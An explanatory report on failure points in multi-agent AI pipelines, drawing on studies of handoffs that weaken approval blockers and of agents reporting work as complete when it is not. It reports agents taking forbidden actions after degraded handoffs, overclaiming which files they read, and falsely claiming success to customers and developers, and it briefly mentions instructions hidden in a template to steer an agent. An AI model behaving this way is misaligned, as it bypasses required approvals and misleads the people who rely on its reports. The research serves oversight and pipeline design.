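# Handoffs and completion points as weak spots in AI agent pipelines

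## What handoffs and completion points are, and how to compare their risks

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. For a long task, people can connect several agents, so that one plans, others carry out parts, and the process ends with a message that the work is finished. A pipeline is such a chain of agents, tools and people. A handoff is a point where work passes from one of them to another, and a completion point is where the work leaves the pipeline and somebody accepts the result or stops checking it. A pipeline can plausibly fail at either point or during the work in between, and comparing these risks requires careful definitions and a little arithmetic.

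Pipelines of this kind are still fairly new in ordinary business. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, which already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some research tools work similarly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent in Anthropic's Claude Research analyses the request, devises a strategy and launches several other agents to search at the same time.

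### One small pipeline

An example adapted from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has all the parts. An employee wants a redacted summary sent to an outside vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares such material externally, and nobody has approved this summary yet. The employee gives the request to a planner. The planner asks a reviewer to check the summary against policy, gets the findings back, and writes instructions for an executor, which can send the summary. The executor then tells the employee that the job is done.

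The planner here is an orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and assigns it. The reviewer and the executor are subagents, which each receive a part. All three consist of a model and a harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and determines when it stops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as this pair. The harness matters for handoffs because a model can only work with the input its harness has assembled.

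A handoff is a transfer of work, information or authority to a component that will continue the task. The example has four: employee to planner, planner to reviewer, reviewer back to planner, and planner to executor. The amount of context passed on varies. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that in the company's software kit for building agents, the receiving agent sees the entire earlier conversation by default, though a developer can add a filter that trims it. Sun and colleagues report that the next agent often works from a summary or a plan without seeing the full context behind it. In the mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the receiver likewise starts from a summary instead of the full upstream workspace. Lost context is therefore common at handoffs, but it isn't part of the definition.

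In the example, the failure occurs at the last of the four. The reviewer correctly reports that approval is missing. This is a blocker, meaning an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone with authority resolves it. The instructions that reach the executor still mention the approval, but as a formality that can be completed later and should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

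### When a final report counts as completion

At a completion point, someone declares the work finished, and whoever relies on it accepts it or stops checking. The executor's message to the employee is the obvious candidate, but it is also a transfer, since information passes from one party to another as it did between the agents. Having a person as the receiver doesn't distinguish it from those earlier transfers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard source for the vocabulary of computer reliability, defines a user as another system that receives service.

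**A transfer counts as completion when the receiver accepts the work, and as a handoff when the receiver continues it.** An employee who reads "sent" and closes the ticket has reached a completion point. If the executor had returned a draft, and the employee had corrected two paragraphs and passed it to the legal department, the same kind of message would have been a handoff.

Agent software contains a version of this distinction. The harness in OpenAI's *Running agents* runs a loop. When the model returns a final output, the loop ends and the result goes back to whoever started it. A handoff instead switches to another agent and runs the loop again. The end of the loop shows only that the agents have stopped. Acceptance happens outside the loop, and may come days later or not at all. Accepting a result is also a more serious step than it looks, because it means depending on the result. Avižienis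 and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and add that the judgment behind it can be implicit, even unthinking.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, only for cases in which control moves to a specialist agent, which then owns the next reply. The guide uses the term "agents as tools" for cases in which a manager agent keeps control and calls specialists as helpers. Both arrangements involve handoffs under the broader definition, because work goes out and results come back, but the choice between them changes the number of handoffs. If the planner in the example wrote the final message itself, the executor's report to the planner would become a fifth handoff, and completion would come one step later.

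Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the executor reports "sent" to the planner, and the planner accepts this without checking and starts on the next item. This is a handoff, because the task continues. But checking has stopped, which is what makes completion risky, and a researcher who sorted failures by the wording of messages might classify this one under completion. Wang and colleagues put handoffs and completion into a single phase, "Terminate and hand off", which covers delivering or accepting completion as well as transferring responsibility, so a count for that phase cannot show which of the two is worse.

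### Where a fault begins and where it escapes

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Avižienis and colleagues define a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

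In the vendor example, the fault is the planner's rewording of a requirement as a formality. The error is the resulting set of instructions, under which sending looks permissible. The failure occurs when the file goes out without approval. That failure may never happen, because many errors have no effect outside the system. Security staff might happen to grant approval an hour before the send, or the executor might check permissions itself and refuse. Sun and colleagues likewise note that, in their experiments, an acceptable final action can conceal a damaged handoff. Anyone who looks only at final outcomes will therefore undercount faults at handoffs.

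Which term applies also depends on where one draws the boundary. When component A delivers bad service to component B, A's failure is an external fault for B, and the chain starts again there. A planner's bad instructions are therefore both a failure of the planner and an external fault for the executor. Saying where a run went wrong requires a rule for choosing a link in the chain.

Wang and colleagues define the fault origin as the earliest step at which the state of the run deviated in a way that led to the failure. They distinguish it from the symptom, which is the step where the bad output appears as final or the run ends. They also distinguish it from the "decisive" step that some other researchers label, where a correction would have avoided the failure. In the example, the origin is the planner's rewording, but an annotator could reasonably call the executor's request decisive, since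 a refusal there would have prevented the failure.

An escape point is a step where an existing fault could have been caught but was passed on. Manufacturers have long investigated the origins of faults separately from their escapes. Siemens' *8D report* explains that a team using the "eight disciplines" method for quality problems investigates separately why a defect occurred and why it reached the customer. AllAboutLean's *The Eight Disciplines Problem Solving (8D)* places the escape point where the process should have detected the problem but did not.

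A fault has one origin but can have several escape points. The planner's fault escaped at the executor, which had the missing approval in its input, and again at the employee, who could have asked whether security had signed off. If the reviewer instead overlooks a customer's name that should have been blacked out, and everyone downstream passes the file along unchanged, the vendor again receives something it should not have. In that case, the fault began in the reviewer's work, and each later handoff was only a chance to catch it.

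Omissions are harder to classify. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text request that leaves out the departure city and cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. By the earliest-step rule, the error originates in the incomplete request. But the booking agent could have asked for the missing details, so its guess seems to be more than a failure to notice. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether cases like this belong under "the handoff" or "the work".

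### What "most exposed" can mean

The most exposed part of a pipeline can mean the part where faults begin or the part where existing faults pass uncaught. The redaction example shows that these can be different parts in a single run.

Comparing risks can also mean looking at where attackers could get in. Someone who wants the unredacted file would look for the step that checks outside material least, and might hide an instruction in a template that the vendor supplies. Avižienis and colleagues treat an attack as a malicious fault from outside, which can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability. Because attackers search for that vulnerability, a step's rate of accidental failure is a poor guide to how attractive a target it is.

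The comparison can also be about where the harm is greatest. Reid and colleagues follow standard practice in treating risk as a matter of both the likelihood of a harm and its severity. A garbled message between planner and reviewer may need only a few minutes of rework, while an email to the vendor cannot be taken back. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of the four handoffs goes wrong in 5% of runs and wastes an hour each time, while completion goes wrong in 15% of runs and wastes ten hours. The expected loss per run is then 0.2 hours from the handoffs together and 1.5 hours from completion.

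### Risk per run and risk per opportunity

Even with severity left out, a bare percentage does not settle which point is riskier. Keep the invented figures: each of the four handoffs lets a fault through 5% of the time, and the single completion check fails 15% of the time. If the handoffs fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them lets a fault through in a given run is

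1 − (1 − 0.05)^4 ≈ 0.185

or 18.5%, against 15% for completion. **Handoffs are worse per run, and completion is three times worse per opportunity.** Both statements describe the same pipeline.

The per-run ranking depends heavily on the number of handoffs. With three handoffs instead of four, their combined risk drops to 14.3%, and completion is worse on both measures. If the planner writes the final message, that adds a fifth handoff and the combined risk rises to 22.6%. A finding that handoffs cause more failures than completion might therefore mean only that the pipelines studied had many handoffs.

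The rate per opportunity and the rate per run are useful for different decisions. In the invented pipeline, something goes wrong at one or more of the five points in 30.8% of runs, again assuming independence. Perfecting one handoff lowers that to 27.1%, while perfecting the completion check lowers it to 18.5%. An engineer with time for one repair should consider the rate per opportunity and how much work the repair takes. Someone deciding whether to split a task among agents needs the rate per run, since every split adds opportunities for failure. Wang and colleagues list both the hazard per opportunity and the failure of the whole task as useful measurements when a run offers repeated chances for something to go wrong.

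Independence is a strong assumption, however. Wang and colleagues give the familiar example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. They warn that this is only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and errors are not independent. The same goes for handoffs. Agents built on one underlying model tend to share its blind spots, so the four handoffs might fail on the same runs. The chance that a run has at least one failed handoff would be 5% if all four always failed together, and 20% if no two ever failed on the same run.

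A check's failure rate can be a share of all runs or only of the runs that reach it with a fault. If a check passes 15% of the faulty work it receives, and a fifth of runs arrive faulty, it lets a fault through in 3% of all runs. Published figures also differ in their denominators. Sun and colleagues built every episode around a blocker that the reviewer had correctly identified, so their rates describe only handoffs that have a blocker to lose. Wang and colleagues report shares of failed runs, which show how failures divide up but not how often agents fail. Neither kind of figure gives the risk per ordinary run without further information, and the two are not directly comparable.

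### Three positions

The first position is that handoffs are the weakest point, because the receiver has to act on an account of the work that may omit or understate something essential.

The second is that completion is the weakest point, because once the work is declared done, there seems to be no reason to keep checking it, and any remaining fault leaves the pipeline with the output.

The third is that most faults begin earlier, during the work itself. Wang and colleagues concluded this after tracing each fault in failed runs to the phase where it began.

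These positions conflict less than they seem to. The third is about where faults begin, and the second is mostly about where they escape. The overlooked customer's name would support both, because the fault began in the reviewer's work and escaped when the employee read "sent" and closed the ticket. The first position can be about either, since a handoff can create a fault or pass one along, so evidence for it has to show which happened.

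## The case that handoffs are the weakest point

Some people consider handoffs the weakest point of a pipeline because an agent that takes over a task sees only what it receives, so it can't tell when the previous agent left out something essential. A later stage can catch an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but it can't check a requirement that nobody passed on.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this argument about safety rules in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They call it "constraint drift" when rules lose influence over actions as work passes through summaries, delegation and tool calls. They argue that a rule stays effective only if it is available when the agent acts, tied to the authority the agent is using, checkable against the action's effects, and recoverable from the records afterwards. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside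 auth" turns into "clean up irrelevant files". Each agent can look compliant because it does what its own instructions allow. They argue for a position and propose a remedy, so evidence about how much agents lose in handoffs must come from other sources.

The vendor example shows that the executor cannot tell a false handoff from a true one by reading it. The planner's claim that approval is a formality is false, but a planner that had obtained a waiver from the security team could have written the same sentence. To check the claim, the executor would have to consult the policy or ask the security team, and its instructions give it no reason to do either.

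### What a successor can restore

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge survives a chain of handoffs. The experiment used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, which the designer of each world could state in full in a 300-character note. The reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with this note and 0.6% without it. Liu then compared two setups. In one, a single agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents made one attempt each and left a 300-character note for the next.

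All six models learned less in a chain of agents passing notes than as a single agent. By the eighth attempt, a chain had only reached the level of a single agent after 2.5 to 4.1 attempts. Fresh agents given the complete record did about as well as the agent that had produced it, so changing agents was not the problem. The two strongest models lost most because each note's author saw only the previous note and one new attempt. When the author could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the worlds where these models had lost most.

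Receivers rarely repaired a faulty note. When a note omitted a rule, the next note supplied it only 14% or 15% of the time with the two strongest models. When a note stated a rule wrongly, one of these models corrected it in 16% of cases and repeated it in 60%, while the other corrected it in 20% and repeated it in 49%. These worlds are synthetic, and Liu does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work.

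Agents can recover more easily from a poor handoff when they have real code to inspect. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), researchers interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 software tasks and had other agents take over. Successors that received only the code often had to rediscover what their predecessors had learned, which took substantially more steps and more text. They could do so because the code was still there to read, whereas the executor in the vendor example has nothing comparable to inspect. A better-written summary can't fill that gap either, since formal treatments such as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* assume that a summary's only possible advantage over the full record is that it is shorter to read.

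### How a blocker loses its force

The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who describe a blocker by four fields: its stop status, the unmet prerequisite, the owner who can resolve it, and a fallback allowed in the meantime. In the example, the stop status is "do not send", the prerequisite is approval from a security review, the owner is the security team, and the fallback is to request approval.

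The planner's handoff keeps only one of the four, the prerequisite, because it still mentions the approval. It turns the stop into permission to proceed, omits who can approve, and replaces the fallback with an instruction to send. Anyone who searched the handoff for the word "approval" would find it and might conclude that nothing was missing.

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes of this kind with six model configurations, using invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or changing audit logs. In each episode, the reviewer correctly identified the blocker, a separate step then produced a handoff, and an executor chose from a fixed list of actions. The underlying permissions never changed, so any weakening of the blocker between the reviewer and the executor came from the handoff.

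The researchers varied the handoff in five ways:

- **Compression:** the writer shortens the handoff, often over several rounds, and fields drop out.
- **Plan assimilation:** the writer puts a plan or deadline first, so that a stop looks like an adjustment to work already under way.
- **Convergence:** the writer repeats agreement or reassurance until the objection looks settled.
- **Ownership deferral:** the writer leaves the approval to the next agent, without naming who has to grant it.
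- **Precedent substitution:** the writer cites an earlier approval or exception in place of a current one.

Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated when the handoff no longer presented it as an active restriction because the writer had omitted it, postponed it, reduced it to a caveat or dropped a field needed to act on it. They recorded separately whether the executor chose a forbidden action. The table gives their main results.

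| Type of handoff | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly (control) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Compression that kept the field structure | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated low-risk framing (convergence) | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

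The deactivation figures depend on an automatic checker, which could reflect the researchers' expectations. To test this, the researchers had five other models judge 240 handoffs without knowing how each had been produced. By majority vote, the models found deactivation in 1.6% of the handoffs meant to preserve the blocker and in 90.4% of those meant to weaken it or repair it only partly.

### Why more damage can lead to fewer forbidden actions

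Repeated compression deactivated almost every blocker, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. Ownership deferral produced about four forbidden actions for every five blockers it deactivated, compared with one for every three under repeated compression. The two measures can rank handoffs differently because deactivation is a property of the handoff text, while a forbidden action is one executor's response to that text.

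A likely explanation is that a compressed handoff leaves out information, while a deferred one gives the executor a reason to go ahead. In one of the deferral examples, the executor receives an old note that looks like an authorization, along with a vague duty to check. Compressed handoffs also lost the safe fallback in only 54.2% of cases, compared with 86.1% for the stop status and 88.9% for the owner. An executor told that it may request approval has an alternative to sending the file. Sun and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, though their repair experiments fit it.

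The ranking is not very secure. The deferral figure comes from 120 episodes with a single handoff, and the compression figure comes from 72 episodes in which a model wrote a simulated chain of stages in one response. A separate set of episodes combined compression over three steps with language about a shared commitment to deliver, and the rate of forbidden actions rose to 83.3%. Compression can therefore be more or less dangerous than deferral, depending on what else the handoff contains.

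### Repairing the handoff or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues tested what would restore safe behaviour by running 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups. Without repair, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognised it in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action.

The researchers also left the handoffs unchanged, with 95.3% of the blockers still deactivated, and changed the executor's instructions instead. A mild prompt to check the visible authorization before acting cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter prompt, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each cut them to zero.

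The fields were not equally useful. In a related test with newly written handoffs, 81.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action when nothing was restored. Restoring one field at a time gave these results:

| Field restored | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Stop status | 0.0% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Owner | 21.9% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% |

The prerequisite did little on its own. This matches the vendor example, in which the executor has the information that approval is missing but requests the send anyway. It lacks the information that a missing approval means it should stop.

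These results probably overstate how well executors reason from complete information. When the researchers restored the fallback, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe one, so executors received part of the answer. The experiment still shows that the wording of a handoff can largely determine what the next agent does.

The two kinds of repair support different conclusions about whether handoffs are the weakest point. Restoring the fields changed only the handoff, and the behaviour changed completely, which is strong evidence that the fault lay there. But the authorization check, one sentence in the executor's prompt, stopped nearly all the harm without changing the handoff. This suggests the executor was an escape point, where the fault could have been caught but wasn't.

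Sun and colleagues answer that a safe response from one agent does not protect the next agent that reads the same record. If the executor in the vendor example refuses to send, the ticket still contains the instructions describing the approval as a formality. Another agent that picks up the ticket the next morning, without the same prompt, starts from the same false premise. This is a good argument for records that several agents share, but it is weaker when a handoff has only one reader and that reader always checks.

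### A lost field name

Handoff losses also occur where nobody set out to cause them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to build working agents for simulated business customers. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviews the customer and delegates the programming to a subagent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes to it and any files already in the workspace. According to the orchestrator's instructions, the contents of an attached file will arrive in a field called `file_data`. If the orchestrator paraphrases this and leaves out the field name, the subagent has to guess it.

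In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was making an agent to review documents for policy violations. The orchestrator told the subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The finished program looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so it never read the document. That program scored 0.37. Another build of the same agent, in which the instructions mentioned the file data, scored 0.50.

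Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds and found this loss in 29 of them, or 9.9%. Only three of the seven tasks involved attachments, so the rate among builds that could have lost the field was 29 in 126, or 23%. The loss accounted for 29 of the 54 contract failures, in which a program mishandled the agreed format for its inputs or outputs. Most of the others arose because the orchestrator had never asked the customer what output was required. **Handoff loss was uncommon across all builds and still the largest cause of this type of failure.**

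Several details weaken the result as evidence against handoffs in general. All 29 losses involve the same field name, and 24 of them come from a single task, whose specification had no section on file formats. The stronger models mostly kept the name. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 relevant builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. Srivastava and colleagues separately classed 190 of 287 builds as failed or low-scoring. Even if all 29 losses were among those 190 builds, they would explain only about 15% of them.

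On the other hand, 29 is a minimum. A field name is easy to trace because it either appears in the code or doesn't. If the orchestrator forgot to pass on a business rule or something the customer had said, the program might be worse, with nothing in the code to show why. The comparison with other harnesses also suggests that the handoff contributes to the problem. In Claude Code and Codex, where the same agent could read the specification and write the code, the three models tested never failed to read an attachment, though those harnesses differ in other ways too.

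### Delegation inside a simulated company

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with far more handoffs. It consists of 300 tasks in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Every task involves at least two departments, and agents cannot use another department's tools, so they have to delegate. The best model completed 62% of the tasks.

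The researchers describe three kinds of delegation failure in the records of failed runs. Sometimes an agent doesn't delegate at all. For example, a human resources agent does its own part of a task but doesn't ask the collaboration specialist to handle the email and meeting. Sometimes an agent delegates with too little information, as when it asks a colleague to publish an article but leaves out the text. And sometimes it delegates at the wrong time. In one run, a developer agent asked a tester to change a file on a code branch that did not exist yet. The request failed, and the developer then created the branch but never asked again.

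The missing article is partly a counterexample to the argument about invisible losses, because the receiving agent noticed that it had no text and asked for it, although the sender's process stopped without supplying it. The vendor handoff is more dangerous because it reads as a complete and sensible instruction. It is also debatable whether a delegation that never happens is a handoff failure, since nothing is transferred. One could as easily call it bad planning by the first agent.

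Yu and colleagues illustrate these three kinds with cases but do not count them, so their relative frequency is unknown. They do call delegation a central source of failure, partly because strong models often pass more than 80% of the checks on individual roles but complete far fewer whole tasks. That gap is weaker evidence than it seems. If a task needs three agents and each succeeds 80% of the time independently, all three succeed in

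0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

or 51% of tasks, without any handoff going wrong.

The results by position in the chain are stronger evidence. The agent that maintains the knowledge base passed 64.4% of its checks when the task began with it, but only 45.7% (391 of 855) when the task began with another agent. The researchers trace many of these later failures to missing or incomplete instructions from upstream agents. However, the tasks in the two groups differed, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

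The results for workflows with three parts are similarly ambiguous. Across models, 77.3% of runs got the first part right, 61.4% the first two, and only 24.5% all three. Yu and colleagues attribute the late drop largely to errors in the final handoff. In one case, an agent sent the email and scheduled the meeting but failed to pass on the remaining work. In another, an ordinary mistake in the work happened to come last, when the agent gave the calendar tool an email address instead of the identifier of the calendar specified in the task.

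### How often handoffs fail without help

Calling handoffs the weakest point requires knowing how often they fail in normal use, which the percentages from Sun and colleagues do not measure. The researchers deliberately produced the kinds of handoffs that weaken blockers and withheld the full policy from the executor. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker and not to stop for a caveat, so an executor that went past a caveat was doing roughly what it had been told. The 60.8% shows how much a bad handoff can affect an agent that trusts it. An agent that could open the policy might do much better.

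Results also varied greatly by model. Averaged over all types of handoff, the rate of forbidden actions ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with extended reasoning on. Liu's experiments give some reason to doubt that better models will make the problem go away, though this variation and Claude Opus 5's perfect record on the field name might suggest it. The strongest model in those experiments, GPT-6 Astra, still lost 19% of what it could have learned. It lost little in the worlds that weaker models found hard and more in difficult worlds that they could barely learn at all.

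Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for errors that arise without pressure. The paper studies compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text writes a summary, discards most of its history and continues from the summary. This is a handoff from an agent to its own successor. Two small open-weight models wrote just over 2,100 summaries of synthetic office and coding tasks. False statements that something was approved or allowed appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%. These figures are minimums, because AI readers examined only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

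The false approvals were rare, but they affected what the successors did. In one episode, a manager approved a change and later withdrew the approval. The summary recorded the approval, with a condition attached, but omitted the withdrawal. The successor made the change in two of four runs, and in none after Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across 120 runs, the same replacement cut unauthorized actions from 24 to seven. However, Chu decided to pool those runs after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

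A low error rate per handoff can also add up over a long task. If a run contains 20 such summaries and errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% gives a 2% chance of at least one false approval, and a rate of 1.3% gives 23%. Twenty is within the range reported in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), where GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, on average, at the lowest threshold tested. At the highest threshold, most models did so twice or less.

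Summaries seem to lose real rules far more often than they invent false ones, though the evidence for the two comes from different models and tasks. In one benchmark used by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were gone. The sample was only two programs and a model judged the results, but nobody had prompted the agents to weaken the rules. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries omitted instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build.

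An agent may still follow a rule that a summary drops, since it may never have been inclined to copy the program. The losses also did little visible damage to the work. Scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge. Salle and colleagues explain that these agents could reread their own files and recover most of what a summary had left out. The rules against cheating were only in the opening message, so an agent could not recover one from its files after a summary omitted it.

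## The case that completion is the weakest point

Any later stage might catch a fault in the middle of a pipeline. Once the work is finished, only the person who accepts it can catch a fault, and a report that the task is done gives that person little reason to look. In the vendor example, the employee who closes the ticket won't learn that security never approved the summary unless someone outside the pipeline complains.

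Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, add that a report is still used after the conversation it ends. A developer or agent who resumes the project later will read the report instead of retracing the work, so a false claim that is missed once "may never be rechecked".

For completion to be the weakest point, agents have to often report that work is finished when it isn't, and people have to rely on those reports. Research on agents from 2026 contains plenty of evidence on how often agents make these false reports, but very little on whether people rely on them.

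### Reviews that agents did not finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent has to review a collection of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. The agents audited a billing service, reviewed an infrastructure configuration, decided whether a payments service was ready for release, vetted mathematical proofs and planned a software team's upcoming work. Each collection fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested, so a lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to lie and included a request to explain how it had scoped the review.

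The researchers then searched the record of each run for text from each file. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. If an agent had missed files, a model judge compared its report with the list of unread files. The judge called the report an overclaim if the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, an omission if the agent didn't mention the gap, and an admission if the agent disclosed it.

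In 67.9% of 1,140 completed runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by making a false claim or by staying silent. This rate varied by model, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers also planted defects in the files, such as a switched-off fraud alarm, and checked which ones each report mentioned.

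| Type of run | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions could be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, in one of the proof reviews, Claude Opus 5 accurately told the user that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the 113 unread proofs in one folder were the main gap.

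It is debatable whether an omission is misleading, since a user who wants a short brief may not care how many files the agent opened. Counting only explicit false claims lowers the rate from 80.4% to 52.8% of incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs. When the researchers had the judge model assess each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91.1% of cases, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

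The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and report that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% figure therefore applies to long and tedious reviews, and an agent that fixes one bug in one file may behave quite differently.

### When subagents do the reading

Delegation might help, because each subagent has less to read. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. They told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review in half the runs and forbade delegation in the other half.

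| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the user | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation made the reviews much better. It also cut the number of misleading reports by a third, because more agents finished the job. Explicit overclaims fell from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%. But agents that still left files unread almost never admitted it, and they more often kept silent about it instead of making a false claim.

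The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares two different groups of reviews, and delegation may simply have completed many of those in which the agent would have admitted a gap. Nearly all of the rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models misled users in almost every incomplete review under both conditions. **More handoffs improved the work without making the reports on unfinished work any more honest.**

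Some of these false reports may have started as handoff losses. A lead agent's information about what its subagents read comes mainly from their reports, so if one skips 20 files without mentioning it, the lead agent may pass on a false claim by mistake. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The experiment doesn't show how often this happened.

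### False success with customers and programmers

An overclaim misstates what the agent did, while false success misstates the result, with the agent claiming that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either.

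Advani analysed 9,876 conversations between agents and simulated customers from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which software compares the final database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. They falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in the airline domain and 48% in the retail domain. Agents failed in roughly 22% of conversations in each of these domains, so about one conversation in ten there ended with a false claim of success.

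In the telecom domain, false success made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer there could also check and change the state of the system, while in the other two domains only the agent could change anything. This is what one would expect if false reports are most common where only the agent can check the result. A customer whose connection still doesn't work can object before the agent closes the conversation, but one waiting for a refund has to take the agent's word for it. Advani makes no causal claim, however. Telecom was the only domain of its kind and produced just 15 false successes, and fixing a connection differs from issuing a refund in many other ways.

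Earlier models had this problem too. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, has public records of agents built on GPT-4 and other models of that generation. Advani looked at the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. When these agents failed a task and recorded an outcome, they recorded success 75.8% of the time. The agents entered this status directly in a database, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted their wording. The figure is out of date as an estimate of what agents do now.

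Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that coding agents had made to real developers, then admitted were wrong or unsupported after the developers challenged them. The analysis started from problems that Tang and colleagues had identified in a study of 20,574 coding sessions. Of the 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Most of the others misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

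These reports often accompany real work, which makes them more convincing. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the request it was supposed to update was unchanged. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version that was still running.

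The 339 claims can't show how often agents make false reports, because a user had to notice each one. They leave out the reports that nobody challenged, which did the most to end checking. For a better estimate, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions, annotated 435 reports from it, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of the reports. That figure includes minor errors, and the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs.

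When users did object, sorting out the problem took a median of three further messages from the user (mean 4.3) and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (mean 12.7). Nobody has a comparable figure for the reports that users accepted, which could have done no harm or a great deal of harm.

### Why confident endings fooled model judges

Few companies can have a person check every conversation, but a second model could read each one and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this with five models and a range of prompts, measuring how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of what the agent was supposed to do.

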